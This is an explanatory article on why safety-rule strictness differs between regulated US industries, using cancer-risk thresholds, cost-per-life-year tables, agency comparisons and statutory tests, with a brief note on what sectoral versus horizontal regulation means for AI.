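# Why safety standards differ between industries when each sector sets its own rules, and what this means for AI

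## How can the strictness of safety rules be compared between industries?

Safety regulation limits the harm that products, workplaces, vehicles and pollution do to people. Governments mostly write it one industry at a time, and the protection it gives differs widely between industries. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new medicine must first prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and that it works. A company that wants to sell a vitamin pill usually does not have to do this. Under a 1994 law, according to FDA's *Dietary Supplements*, makers of supplements judge the safety of their own products, and the agency can act against a dangerous one after it reaches the market. In a 2014 FDA survey cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Dietary Supplements*, more than half of those who took vitamin and mineral supplements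 thought that the government approved them before sale.

Safety law is written separately for each industry partly because inspectors need specialised knowledge. An inspector who can judge the welds of a reactor vessel is of little use in a slaughterhouse. The other reasons are largely historical. Legislatures tend to act on whichever hazard has their attention, and each act brings its own wording and sometimes its own agency. *A Survey of Residual Cancer Risks* (Sadowitz and Graham, 1995) lists the resulting American laws on cancer risk. Congress banned cancer-causing substances in food three times, for food additives in 1958, colourings in 1960 and animal drugs in 1968. For chemicals in the environment, it wrote separate statutes on air, rivers and lakes, drinking water, abandoned hazardous waste sites and working ones.

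Under sector-by-sector regulation, each industry has its own safety law or regulator. A horizontal rule applies the same requirements to all sectors. Most countries use both. American agencies, for example, regulate under sectoral statutes, but presidents since the early 1980s have also required or encouraged agencies of every kind to weigh the costs of their rules against the benefits, which is a horizontal duty. The choice matters for artificial intelligence because the same model can be used in a medical device, a car and a bank's lending software. A government then has to decide whether three regulators should each set requirements for the model or one rule should cover all three uses. The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent attempt at a largely horizontal rule.

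Most of the evidence on how sectors differ comes from the United States, where seven federal agencies do most of the safety regulation. FDA covers medicines, medical devices and most food. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) covers meat, poultry and processed eggs, and its inspectors work inside slaughterhouses. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits air and water pollution, registers pesticides and oversees the clean-up of hazardous waste. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets standards for workplaces. Two of the agencies are part of the Department of Transportation (DOT). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, airlines and pilots, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for cars and can order recalls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and regulates other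 civilian uses of radioactive material.

### What makes a rule strict

The strictness of a safety rule is how much protection it requires in practice. It has four parts: the rule's scope, the level of risk it permits, the proof it requires and its enforcement.

A rule's scope is the range of products, people and hazards it covers, and a severe rule with a narrow scope may protect very little. In the early 1990s, American law forbade cancer-causing pesticide residues in processed food if processing concentrated them. Sadowitz and Graham explain that if processing did not concentrate the residue, EPA could allow small amounts and weigh the cancer risk against the pesticide's benefits to farmers and consumers. The same chemical on the same crop could therefore be subject to either a ban or a weighing of risks and benefits, depending on how the crop was processed.

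Permitted risk is the harm a rule allows. Legislatures sometimes set it as a number, but far more often they write a phrase such as "ample margin of safety" and leave the regulator to choose the number.

Safety rules can be compared by who has to prove what, and when. Medicines need pre-market approval, so a regulator must accept the evidence of safety before the first sale. Under self-certification, American carmakers declare that their cars meet the standard, and the regulator checks afterwards. Since a 1980 Supreme Court ruling, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, has had to show that a risk is significant before it may adopt a rule to reduce it. California's Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure on toxic chemicals, instead requires the business to show that a release carries a lifetime cancer risk below 1 in 100,000.

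Enforcement is the inspection, testing and punishment that make people follow the rule. It is the hardest of the four to judge from the text of the law.

### Measures of risk and cost

No single number captures all four parts, so researchers work with partial ones. Residual risk is the risk that remains when everyone obeys a standard in full. For substances that cause cancer, regulators usually give it as the added chance of getting cancer over a lifetime. The formula in RAIS's *Chemical Risk Guide*, from a risk-assessment service at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is in essence a multiplication:

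*lifetime cancer risk = exposure × potency*

Exposure is the average daily intake, or for a gas the concentration in the air, and potency is the added risk per unit of exposure. For benzene, a pollutant in car exhaust that causes leukaemia, EPA (2016) put the potency at 2.2 to 7.8 chances of cancer in a million for each microgram per cubic metre that a person breathes throughout life. *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) describes a British objective for benzene, set in 1997, of 5 parts per billion, or about 16 micrograms per cubic metre. Multiplying that concentration by the potency gives a residual risk of roughly 35 to 125 in a million.

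Such figures are less comparable than they look. The potency term is often not a best estimate. For substances that people swallow, it is usually the slope factor, which is an upper bound near the 95% confidence limit, according to the National Academies' *Definitions of Selected Terms*. The exposure term depends on whose exposure the regulator considers. FDA used a limit of 1 in a million to protect some 200 million Americans who ate meat, whereas, according to Sadowitz and Graham, some EPA offices applied the same number to one hypothetical person with the highest exposure. The choice of model also matters. In 1973 FDA proposed to treat a risk of 1 in 100 million from animal-drug residues as negligible, and a few years later it settled on 1 in a million. FDA had also switched to a more cautious model, which gives a higher risk for the same dose, so the rule did not become a hundred times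 looser.

The risk a rule permits can also differ greatly from the risk people actually face. In the early 1990s, NRC's dose limit for nuclear plant workers corresponded to a lifetime cancer risk well above 1 in 100, but plants generally kept doses much lower. NRC usually set moderate limits and required plants to go below them as cost and technology allowed, while EPA tended to set very ambitious limits and then grant exemptions case by case. In a 1993 statement issued with EPA, NRC judged that the two approaches had largely the same practical effect, although the agencies' acceptable risks differed by about a factor of ten.

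Economists approach strictness through money. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), a survey of 587 American measures, uses the net cost of a measure for each year of life it saves:

*cost per life-year saved = (cost of the measure − savings it brings) ÷ years of life saved*

A summary of this research by NCPA, an American think tank, includes the example of controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants. They cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life a decade, which came to $5.4 million per life-year. Ten years of controls cost $28 million, so the analysts must have credited each prevented death with only about five years of life. This may be because analysts commonly count years gained far in the future at less than full value. If they had credited each death with twenty years, the same rule would have cost $1.4 million per life-year.

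A high cost per life-year saved is some evidence that the regulator was strict, but it can equally mean that the hazard was small or the control inefficient. A rule can also have a low cost per life-year even if hardly anyone obeys it. The ratio leaves out non-fatal injuries and illnesses, which is a serious gap when comparing an industry that mostly maims people with one that mostly gives them cancer.

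The value of a statistical life is the sum that a regulator counts as the benefit of preventing one expected death. It starts from what people would pay to reduce their own risk slightly:

*value of a statistical life = average payment per person ÷ reduction in each person's risk of death*

In the worked example in EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would each pay $100 on average to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. The group can then expect one fewer death, for which it would pay $10 million in total. EPA stresses that this is not an estimate of what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, puts this figure, called the value of a statistical life, at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. A regulator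 that decided purely by costs and benefits at that value would adopt a measure costing $10 million per prevented death and drop the phosphorus controls, which cost $28 million per prevented death.

Many regulators do not decide by comparing total costs and benefits, and some are not allowed to. Only one federal environmental statute, the Safe Drinking Water Act, explicitly calls for formal benefit-cost analysis, and the Clean Air Act's provisions on air quality standards prohibit it. Two agencies could therefore use the same value and still write rules of very different stringency. Comparing totals also ignores who gains and who pays. EPA (2024) accepts in its guidelines for economic analysis that the value should ideally vary with the people at risk and the type of risk, but analysts rarely have the time or money for that, so they use existing estimates.

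An agency can even have a dollar value for health benefits and stop applying it. In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). EPA said its earlier practice had often given the public "false precision and confidence". Its analysis of a rule on new combustion turbines estimated the cost to industry at roughly $22.6 million a year but gave no dollar figure for the health benefits, as Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments* reported. EPA said it would keep quantifying the emissions until it trusted the modelling enough to put a dollar value on them. W. Kip Viscusi, a Vanderbilt law professor who helped develop the government's method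 of valuing health risks, objected in an email quoted by Carrier Management (2026) that the air rules in question account for a dominant share of the mortality benefits of recent EPA regulation.

### How a standard weakens

Dilution is the weakening of a standard. A government can dilute a standard by narrowing its scope, lowering its level, delaying it or not enforcing it.

The usual way to narrow scope is a carve-out, a provision that removes one industry or product from a general rule. Congress put one into the 1968 law on animal drugs, allowing farmers to use a drug that caused cancer as long as an approved test found no residue in the meat. The clean-up of abandoned waste sites is an example of a lower level of protection. EPA first proposed to accept lifetime cancer risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, but its final range was 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, ten times looser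 at both ends.

Britain delayed its benzene standard. The objective it set in 1997 was to take effect only in 2004, and officials expected that by then better engines and fuels would meet it with little burden on drivers. Hood and Rothstein add that the long wait left room to change the target if it began to look out of reach. With pesticides in drinking water, Britain did not enforce the limit, which a 1980 European directive had set at 0.1 parts per billion. When tests showed that many supplies exceeded it, ministers formally advised water companies that they need not observe it so long as they met looser, health-based limits.

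Dilution here means a fall in the protection that a rule demands, whether or not anyone is harmed. The British government had scientific advice that most of the breaches posed no health hazard, and the directive's limit was a stand-in for zero that ignored how toxic each pesticide was. Even if the ministers were right about the toxicology, this can still count as dilution, because a limit that had been binding no longer was.

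### Risk regulation regimes

The water case is hard to describe if "the standard" means only the number in the directive. The political scientist Christopher Hood and his collaborators proposed a larger unit, the risk regulation regime, which is the whole set of organisations, rules and habits through which a state controls a particular risk. Hood, Rothstein and colleagues (1999), in *Explaining risk regulation regimes*, compared four British regimes, and tested rival explanations for them, by looking separately at how the state gathers information, sets standards and changes behaviour. A heating system similarly needs a thermometer, a dial and a boiler, and turning up the dial does nothing if the thermometer is broken. Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin (2001), in *The Government of Risk*, argue that different forces may shape different parts of the same regime, so a strict standard need not come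 with diligent inspection.

According to officials whom Hood and Rothstein interviewed, everyone at first assumed that British water supplies met the European limit for pesticides, so extensive monitoring seemed unnecessary. Monitoring and publication of the results became mandatory in 1989, when the government privatised the water companies of England and Wales. Over the next decade or so, the companies spent around £2 billion on compliance, passed the cost on to their customers, and generally came to meet the limit, which was still 0.1 parts per billion.

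Regulation of radon in workplaces was less successful. Radon is a natural radioactive gas that seeps from the ground, collects in buildings and can cause lung cancer. *Neglected Risk Regulation* (Rothstein, 2002) cites an expert's estimate that exposure at work may cause as many as 250 lung cancers a year in the United Kingdom, which is comparable to the number of fatal workplace accidents. Regulations dated from 1985, but some seventeen years later fewer than 10,000 of 110,000 workplaces in England and Wales had been tested.

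Rothstein attributes the neglect to the circumstances in which inspectors worked. Most were generalists who looked for visible hazards, and radon can be detected only with special instruments. They saw little reason to blame an employer for the rock beneath a building. Their superiors gave them no credit for pursuing radon, and in the early 1990s a deregulating government had discouraged vigorous enforcement. Radon was not specific to any one industry, so unions and employers seldom raised it either. Rothstein calls the general pattern "institutional attenuation", meaning that an organisation weakens its inspectors' sense of a risk or of the importance of the rules on it.

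Business resistance does not explain the neglect. A radon test cost £160 on average and remedial work £1,500. When one council in the English Midlands asked 500 businesses to test, it had to serve enforcement notices on only 18.

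## How large are the differences between sectors?

The widest comparison of American safety measures is a 1995 survey of 587 of them, *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*. Tammy Tengs and colleagues at Harvard searched published economic analyses for anything that lowers a particular group's chance of dying early, including vaccinations, advice about smoking, aircraft safety, fire prevention and limits on benzene. Analysts had counted costs and deaths in different ways, so the team set common definitions and revised the published estimates where necessary and possible.

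Half of the measures cost less than $42,000 per life-year saved. The median was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for toxic substance control. By agency, the median was about $23,000 for the FAA's measures and about $7.6 million for the EPA's. Some measures saved more money than they cost, and others cost more than $10 billion per life-year.

Cost per life-year is a poor measure of strictness. It would make EPA some 300 times as strict as FAA, which is hard to believe because FAA certifies aircraft, airlines and pilots before they fly. More likely, many aviation measures are cheap for the number of lives they save. The medical figure is even less useful for comparing regulators, because most of the medical measures are treatments, tests or advice, and their cost is no evidence of how strictly FDA approves a medicine. The comparison between injuries and toxic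 substances is more relevant, because many of the measures in both groups are rules that an agency adopted or could have adopted.

Part of that gap comes from timing. A seat belt prevents a death on the day of the crash, while a limit on a carcinogen may prevent one decades later. Suppose a rule costs $10 million a year and prevents five deaths a year, each of which would have cost fifteen years of life:

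*$10,000,000 ÷ (5 × 15) ≈ $133,000 per life-year*

Now suppose that each death lies twenty years off. Analysts would usually discount those years, that is, count them at less than full value. At 5% a year, a life-year saved twenty years from now counts for about 38% of one saved today:

*$10,000,000 ÷ (75 ÷ 1.05²⁰) ≈ $354,000 per life-year*

The rule costs the same and saves the same people, but the twenty-year delay makes it look 2.7 times as expensive. Tengs and Graham discounted each life-year separately at 5%, from the year in which the person would have lived it, which brings the example to about $511,000. A twenty-year delay still explains only a small part of the 58-fold gap between $48,000 and $2.8 million. At 5%, a delay would have to last more than eighty years to produce the whole gap. Most of it must come from which measures were on the list.

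### The dispute over cost-per-life tables

Such rankings had political weight before the 1995 survey appeared. In 1986 John Morrall, an economist at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), ranked 44 federal rules by cost per life saved. The costs ranged from $100,000 to $72 billion, and a third of the rules cost more than $100 million per life saved. OMB published a ranking of 50 rules with the 1992 budget and called it a league table. Arrow, Cropper and other prominent economists argued that moving money between safety rules could save many lives with fewer resources.

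In a second study, Tengs and Graham examined 185 measures with national data and estimated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones would save 60,200 more lives a year. Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder", and in 2001 he became head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations.

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, went back to the sources of these tables. *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* (Heinzerling, 1998) pointed out that many of the costliest rules in Morrall's ranking had never taken effect, and that agencies had rejected many of them because the costs outweighed the benefits. Morrall had also discounted future lives at 10% a year. He estimated that OSHA's limit on arsenic in workplaces would save 11.7 lives a year, but discounting reduced this to about 0.35, as if the lives would be saved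 some 37 years later. With the agencies' own estimates and no discounting, all but two of the 44 rules cost less than $5 million per life saved. Economists at the time commonly put the value of a statistical life at $3 million to $7 million. The cost per life saved could still differ fiftyfold between rules, but no longer by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

The environmental part of the second Harvard study was no better. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling 2002) reports that EPA had put into effect only 11 of the study's 90 environmental measures. Thirty-one of the 90 were bans on asbestos products. EPA never banned ten of these products, and a federal court struck down the bans on the other 21. Some measures appeared more than once because different analysts had studied them. The controls on radioactive emissions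 from phosphorus plants, the $5.4 million example from the NCPA summary, were listed five times. In the 1995 survey, one estimate for controlling arsenic at glass plants was $2.3 million per life-year and another was $51 million. EPA had never proposed the most expensive measure in that survey, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per life-year.

Tengs (2002), in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, answered these criticisms. The 1995 survey had disclosed that it included measures nobody had put into effect. For the second study, the team had asked experts how widely each measure was already in use, and the experts thought that some firms controlled toxic substances without a rule requiring it. Tengs also noted that many non-environmental measures had uncounted benefits too, so omitting them need not favour one side. Tengs defended discounting by arguing that without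 it nobody would ever spend money on saving lives today, because money left in the bank could always save more lives later.

In *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*, Heinzerling (2002) objected to counting unadopted measures as current spending, though not to listing them, because money that no firm is spending cannot be moved to vaccinations. Counting them as spending is the weakest point of the 60,200 figure. It is hard to see why a company would volunteer for controls that cost millions of dollars per life, and Tengs did not say which measures the experts had in mind or why they thought so. On uncounted benefits, Heinzerling replied that pollution controls almost always protect nature as well as people, whereas a helmet law protects only people. That seems right about the direction of the error, but nobody in the exchange measured its size.

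Whether to discount future lives is harder to settle. The argument for discounting is that $40 million invested at 10% nearly doubles in seven years and may then save almost twice as many lives. Heinzerling observed that this argument fails if the cost of saving a life rises as fast as the investment grows, or if the chance to save it has passed. For example, a factory cannot take back in 2040 the benzene it releases today. Whether a life saved in thirty years should count for less than one saved now is ultimately a moral choice, and readers who reject discounting can use the $133,000 figure in the example above instead of the $354,000.

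Richard Parker, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, added a simpler objection in an article for the Center for American Progress. Two of the 185 measures accounted for two-thirds of the 60,000 lives, and nine accounted for 95%, so the study had found a few neglected opportunities more than general disorder. Parker also examined a table by the economist Robert Hahn that listed 41 of 136 major rules as having zero benefit. One of those rules protected 3.9 million farm workers from acute pesticide poisoning, a kind of benefit that Hahn's method did not count.

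The costs and benefits in all these tables are also mostly forecasts. Congress's audit office, GAO (1987), studied one regulatory decision each at FDA, OSHA and EPA and found that none of the agencies had checked afterwards whether its rule reduced the risk. GAO acknowledged that three cases are too few to judge the agencies by, but any ranking that relies on such estimates reflects what analysts expected. There are also simple mistakes. The NCPA summary says that seat belts on 3% of school buses cost $1.6 million a year and save one child a year, but also that they cost $2.8 million per life-year. These figures are inconsistent, because saving one child's life for $1.6 million comes to less than $100,000 per life-year, even with 5% discounting.

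Parker (2006), in *The Empirical Roots of the 'Regulatory Reform' Movement*, reports that defenders of the tables mostly accepted that they had altered agency estimates and left out unquantified benefits. They replied that policy reasons justified this, that it hardly changed the results, or that there was no alternative. Parker's most important complaint is that most of the tables can reveal only rules that are too strict. A hazard that no agency has regulated has no cost to list, so it never appears. This is a serious fault when comparing sectors, because an industry with one expensive rule and ten neglected hazards would look like the strictest.

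### When agencies decide to act

The expensive measures that EPA turned down are evidence of how it makes decisions. *Cancer risk management* (Travis, Richter and colleagues, 1987) examined 132 federal decisions on cancer-causing substances, most of them from the early 1980s. It included only decisions for which an agency had estimated the risk before choosing whether to regulate. For each one it recorded, where possible, the highest plausible lifetime risk to the most exposed person, the number of people exposed and the number of cancers expected.

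The pattern was more regular than expected. When the most exposed members of the public faced a lifetime risk above about 4 in 1,000, agencies always acted. When the risk was below 1 in a million, they acted only once, in an FDA case. Between those levels, agencies regulated a substance if doing so cost less than about $2 million per life saved and left it alone if it cost more. Cost figures were available for only 23 chemicals, but the $2 million threshold was close to EPA's guidance at the time, under which $1.5 million per life saved was worth spending.

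Both thresholds depended on the number of people exposed. If a substance reached the whole country, agencies always acted on risks of about 3 in 10,000 or more and never on risks below 1 in a million. For small groups, they never acted on risks below 1 in 10,000. EPA explained one such decision in the early 1980s, when it declined to regulate the same phosphorus plants that later became a standard example of waste. It wrote that, on individual risk alone, "this relatively high risk might well have led to a decision to regulate", but the expected number of cancers was very small.

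These results fit Heinzerling's count of unadopted measures well. The imaginary rule in the discounting example costs $10 million to prevent five deaths, or $2 million per life, which is the cutoff that Travis and colleagues found. Even after full discounting, it costs $511,000 per life-year, less than a fifth of the $2.8 million median for toxic substances. A typical toxin measure in the 1995 survey would therefore have failed the cost test that agencies seem to have used, unless the risk was so high that they ignored cost. The median reflects what analysts studied more than what firms had to do.

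Agencies may not have been equally strict. Travis and colleagues measured risk before regulation, which shows when an agency acted but not how far it reduced the risk. Sadowitz and Graham studied the risk that remained after regulation and found that figures from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million mattered in one programme or another. They also cite a 1987 review of three agencies that found no common level below which a risk was insignificant. The two studies' findings can both be true, since two agencies may both act on a risk of 1 in 100 but reduce it to very different levels.

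The consistency also had a wide gap between risks of 4 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. Those risks differ by a factor of 4,000, and over most of that range the outcome depended on an estimate of cost. Nearly all of the decisions in the main comparison also came from the Reagan administration. Travis and colleagues say that before 1980, agencies generally agreed that 1 in a million was negligible regardless of how many people were exposed. The higher threshold for small groups appeared only after 1983. Part of the consistency may therefore reflect one administration's policy, which tolerated more risk than before.

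### Two agencies and one hazard

Radiation is a cleaner test because NRC and EPA both regulate it, so the hazard is the same for both agencies. The tenfold gap in their 1993 statement was between NRC's acceptable lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1,000 and the upper end of EPA's range for air pollutants and abandoned waste sites, 1 in 10,000. The lower end of EPA's range, 1 in 1,000,000, is a thousand times below NRC's figure. Sadowitz and Graham collected the main figures in force or newly adopted at that time, and the table lists them in order.

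| Standard, early 1990s | Lifetime cancer risk at the limit |
|---|---|
| NRC, workers at nuclear plants | well above 1 in 100 |
| EPA, indoor radon (advice only) | 1 in 100 |
| NRC, the public, routine plant operation | 3.5 in 1,000 |
| NRC, the public, low-level waste sites | 8.75 in 10,000 |
| EPA, the public, spent nuclear fuel | 5 in 10,000 |
| NRC, safety goal for people living near plants | 1.4 in 10,000 |
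| EPA, air pollutants and abandoned waste sites | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million |

The variation within each agency is as striking as the gap between them. NRC's figures for the public differ by a factor of 25, and EPA advised action on radon only at a risk a hundred times higher than the maximum it accepted at a waste site. Some of this variation comes from how the agencies measure risk. When EPA set its standard for spent fuel, it acknowledged that 5 in 10,000 seemed high compared with its other programmes. But the new figure covered the dose to the whole body from every exposure route, while the other programmes counted one route at a time.

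Scientific evidence could not settle the disagreement between EPA and NRC. GAO testified in 2000 that American radiation limits for the public had no conclusively verified scientific basis. Below about 100 millirem (a unit of radiation dose) a year, regulators assume that any dose carries some cancer risk and that doubling the dose doubles the risk. In 1994, GAO had urged the two agencies to agree on how much radiation risk to the public was acceptable. They formed a joint committee but still disagreed in 2000, when GAO published its main report with "EPA and NRC Disagreement Continues" in the title.

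The agencies could tolerate the disagreement because plants had a duty to go below NRC's limits where they could, known as ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"). In 2026 NRC proposed to drop that duty. It would keep the dose limits and use a "graded approach" that required stronger precautions as doses came closer to them, McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the commission was removing ambiguity without lowering the bar on safety, and that he did not expect major changes at the large existing reactors. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, noted that people living near nuclear sites could receive higher doses than they do now. In late August the commission was preparing to go ahead, according to *Nuclear regulator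 prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026).

Much depends on this duty, because the dose limit alone allows a large cancer risk. The limit for workers is 5 rem, or 5,000 millirem, a year. NRC's dose-to-risk conversion from the early 1990s implies a cancer risk of about 2.5 in 1,000 from one year at the limit, so a worker who received the full dose every year for forty years would have an added risk of about 1 in 10. Actual doses have been far lower, and ALARA is presumably one reason. If NRC removes ALARA and the graded approach requires little at doses well below the limits, the rule will be weaker even if careful operators change nothing. The 1993 judgement that the two agencies' approaches had largely the same practical effect would then no longer be true of their rules.

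### The same risks in two countries

Comparing sectors within one country mixes differences in rules with differences in hazards. One way to avoid this is to compare how two governments regulate the same hazard. Jianhua Xu of Peking University, Jonathan Wiener of Duke University and the doctoral student Huanhong Li drew a random sample of 45 environmental risks and scored the written rules of the United States and China as they stood in January 2017. They describe the results in *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Environmental Risk Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review.

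The United States was stricter on 27 risks and China on 13, and the two were level on five. The overall score was only 0.06, on a scale where zero means equal strictness and a positive score means the United States is stricter. American rules were stricter in chemicals, energy, manufacturing and the environmental sector, and Chinese rules were stricter in transport and agriculture. For 22 of the risks, some evidence showed that the United States was stricter and some showed that China was. American air quality standards, for example, were stricter overall but looser on one aspect of nitrogen dioxide.

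Xu and Wiener take this as evidence against the idea that a country has one national style of regulation, and research on Europe and the United States has found a similar mixture. The sample was random, which is an advantage over the cost tables, where a measure appeared only if somebody had chosen to study it. But the scores cover only the text of the rules. A Chinese rule and an American rule can match on paper and differ greatly in how often inspectors visit, and radon in British workplaces shows how large that difference can be.

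### When a difference is justified

Equal residual risk in every industry would be a poor goal. Suppose two industries expose people to the same risk, but reducing it costs $50,000 per life-year saved in one and $5 million in the other. An extra $5 million would save a hundred life-years in the first industry and one in the second. A government that wants the most protection for a given cost would therefore reduce risk further in the first industry and accept more risk in the second. On this view, unequal risks are acceptable, but a large difference between industries in the cost of saving one more life-year is a warning sign.

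Parker replied to Graham that money a chemical company does not spend on a filter stays with the company and does not pay for anyone's vaccination. The calculation is a good guide to which rule an agency should write next, but it does not show that a strict rule in one industry kills people in another.

The number of people exposed can also justify a difference. A 1 in 1,000 risk of cancer among a thousand neighbours of a factory means one expected case. A 1 in a million risk among 230 million people, the American population in the early 1980s, means 230. It makes sense to worry more about the smaller individual risk, and agencies did so. But the thousand neighbours may reasonably resent getting less protection because they are few. EPA's approach to toxic air pollutants, which the courts and Congress accepted, addresses both concerns. It holds that nobody should face a risk above 1 in 10,000,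 whatever the cost of preventing it. Below that level, EPA tries to bring as many people as possible under 1 in a million, and may take cost into account.

The strength of the evidence is another good reason for limits to differ. For hazardous waste incinerators, EPA set the risk limit at 1 in a million for substances with strong evidence that they cause cancer and at 1 in 100,000 for those with weaker evidence.

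Consent is a harder case. By the NRC's figures, a year at the limit for nuclear workers carried about fifty times the cancer risk of a year at the limit for the public. The usual defence is that workers know about the radiation, are trained and paid for accepting it, and can leave, while people who live next to the plant have not agreed to any risk. This defence depends on people knowing the risk. Employees in a British basement that had not been tested for radon could not accept a risk that nobody had measured. Buyers of vitamin pills who wrongly believe that the government has approved them are in a similar position.

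A difference is hard to defend when it would disappear if the two products swapped regulators. The same pesticide residue, for example, was subject to a ban in one food and a weighing of benefits in another, and the person eating it could not tell which law applied. EPA's rules for working and abandoned waste sites may have given similar protection in the end, though they treated the same risk differently. A risk of 1 in 50,000 at a working site required a study of clean-up options, while at an abandoned site EPA's 1991 policy told managers not to clean up a risk of that size without a good reason. But any clean-up at either kind of site only had to bring the risk into the same range.

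The difference in protection between people living near nuclear plants and people living near chemical plants is more troubling, because neither group chose the exposure and neither is obviously larger. In the early 1990s, the NRC's limit on public radiation exposure allowed about 35 times the risk that the EPA would accept from a toxic air pollutant. The NRC could defend its looser limit as a backstop while ALARA also required doses to be kept as low as reasonably achievable. Without ALARA, it would have to defend the limit on its own merits.

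## Does the law behind each regulator explain the differences?

Protection may be unequal because legislatures ordered it, with each agency being as strict as its statute requires. NRC and EPA work under different statutes, and so do FDA and OSHA. Chemicals are a good test of this explanation because one substance can fall under several laws. Asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases, is an example. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), EPA can restrict asbestos in industrial products, while OSHA limits how much of it workers breathe. But TSCA does not cover cosmetics, as Rothschild explains in *Unreasonable Risk* (2023). When government tests found asbestos in Johnson & Johnson's baby powder in 2019, the case therefore fell to FDA under a third law.

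### Four legal tests

*Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals* (Rosenthal, Gray and Graham, 1992) found that American statutes on carcinogens mostly describe the required protection in words rather than numbers, and sorted them by the kind of test they use. For example, the Clean Air Act's section on toxic pollutants was based on health, and the Clean Water Act on what technology can achieve. The table lists the four tests that come up most often in disputes over food, farming, workplaces and industrial chemicals.

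| Test | Law | What counts | Who must make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero risk | Delaney Clause on food additives, 1958 | Whether the substance causes cancer in people or animals | The maker, before sale |
| Risks against benefits | Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) | Harm to health and nature, set against economic and social benefits | The maker, before sale |
| Significant risk, then feasibility | Occupational Safety and Health Act, 1970 | Whether the risk is significant, then how far industry can reduce it | OSHA |
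| Unreasonable risk | TSCA, 1976, amended in 2016 | Until 2016, risk and cost together; since then, risk alone decides whether EPA must act | EPA, for chemicals already on sale |

The last column matters as much as the others because, when nobody has good data on a substance, whoever has to make the case will lose. Without data, a food additive stays off the market while an industrial solvent stays on it. People would therefore be better protected from food additives than from solvents even if Congress had written the same acceptable risk into both laws.

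### The Delaney paradox

Under the Delaney Clause the dose makes no difference, and FDA looked for ways around this. For animal drugs, it interpreted "no residue" to mean a residue that posed a negligible cancer risk, which it eventually set at 1 in a million. According to Sadowitz and Graham, this was the first recorded use of cancer risk assessment in the United States. In the 1980s, FDA tried to apply the same limit to colour additives, which include dyes for food, drugs and cosmetics. A federal court stopped it in 1987, ruling that Congress had not allowed even a negligible cancer risk.

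With pesticides, the Delaney clause meant that EPA had to ban some uses but could weigh the benefits of others, a split that Sadowitz and Graham call the "Delaney Paradox". Suppose fresh tomatoes carry 1 part per million of a pesticide, and a factory boils six kilograms of them down to one kilogram of paste without destroying any residue. The paste then contains 6 parts per million, but someone who eats all of it swallows exactly as much pesticide as someone who eats the six kilograms of tomatoes. Yet if the pesticide caused cancer in animals, EPA could allow it on the raw tomatoes after weighing its benefits under FIFRA, but had to forbid it in the paste, however small the risk.

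In 1988, EPA tried to treat a risk of 1 in a million as negligible for both raw and processed food, as the National Research Council had recommended. A federal appeals court rejected that policy in 1992 as incompatible with the Delaney Clause. In 1996, Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause and set one test for raw and processed food, a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. This loosened the rule for processed food but tightened it for raw food, because in most cases EPA could no longer count the benefits to farmers as a reason to allow a residue.

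This example best supports the legal explanation because the agencies wanted the same standard for both foods, the courts held them to the statute, and the difference disappeared when Congress changed the text. But the Delaney Clause was unusual in leaving an agency almost nothing to interpret.

### Benzene and OSHA's burden of proof

OSHA's statute directs it to protect workers from toxic substances as far as feasible. In the 1970s, OSHA took this to mean that it should reduce exposure to any carcinogen to the lowest level industry could achieve. It therefore cut the limit for benzene from 10 parts per million to 1 without estimating how many cancers this would prevent. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, holding that OSHA must first show that a risk is significant.

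Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that a reasonable person might well consider a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1,000 significant, but could not consider 1 in a billion significant. He left OSHA free to choose within that millionfold range according to the number of workers exposed, the severity of the harm and the quality of the evidence. OSHA has generally used 1 in 1,000. Sadowitz and Graham report that unions objected because OSHA and some industry lawyers were treating Stevens's example of a significant risk as the level below which risks did not matter. The unions had a point, since neither the statute nor the opinion obliged OSHA to stop at 1 in 1,000. EPA's ceiling for toxic air pollutants, 1 in 10,000, was ten times stricter.

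In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Court added that OSHA does not have to weigh costs against benefits. Once OSHA has shown a significant risk, it must reduce that risk as far as industry can manage technically and financially. OSHA returned to benzene with estimates of the risk and in 1987 adopted a limit of 1 part per million, the same limit the Court had struck down. The burden of proof had delayed this protection for workers by about nine years.

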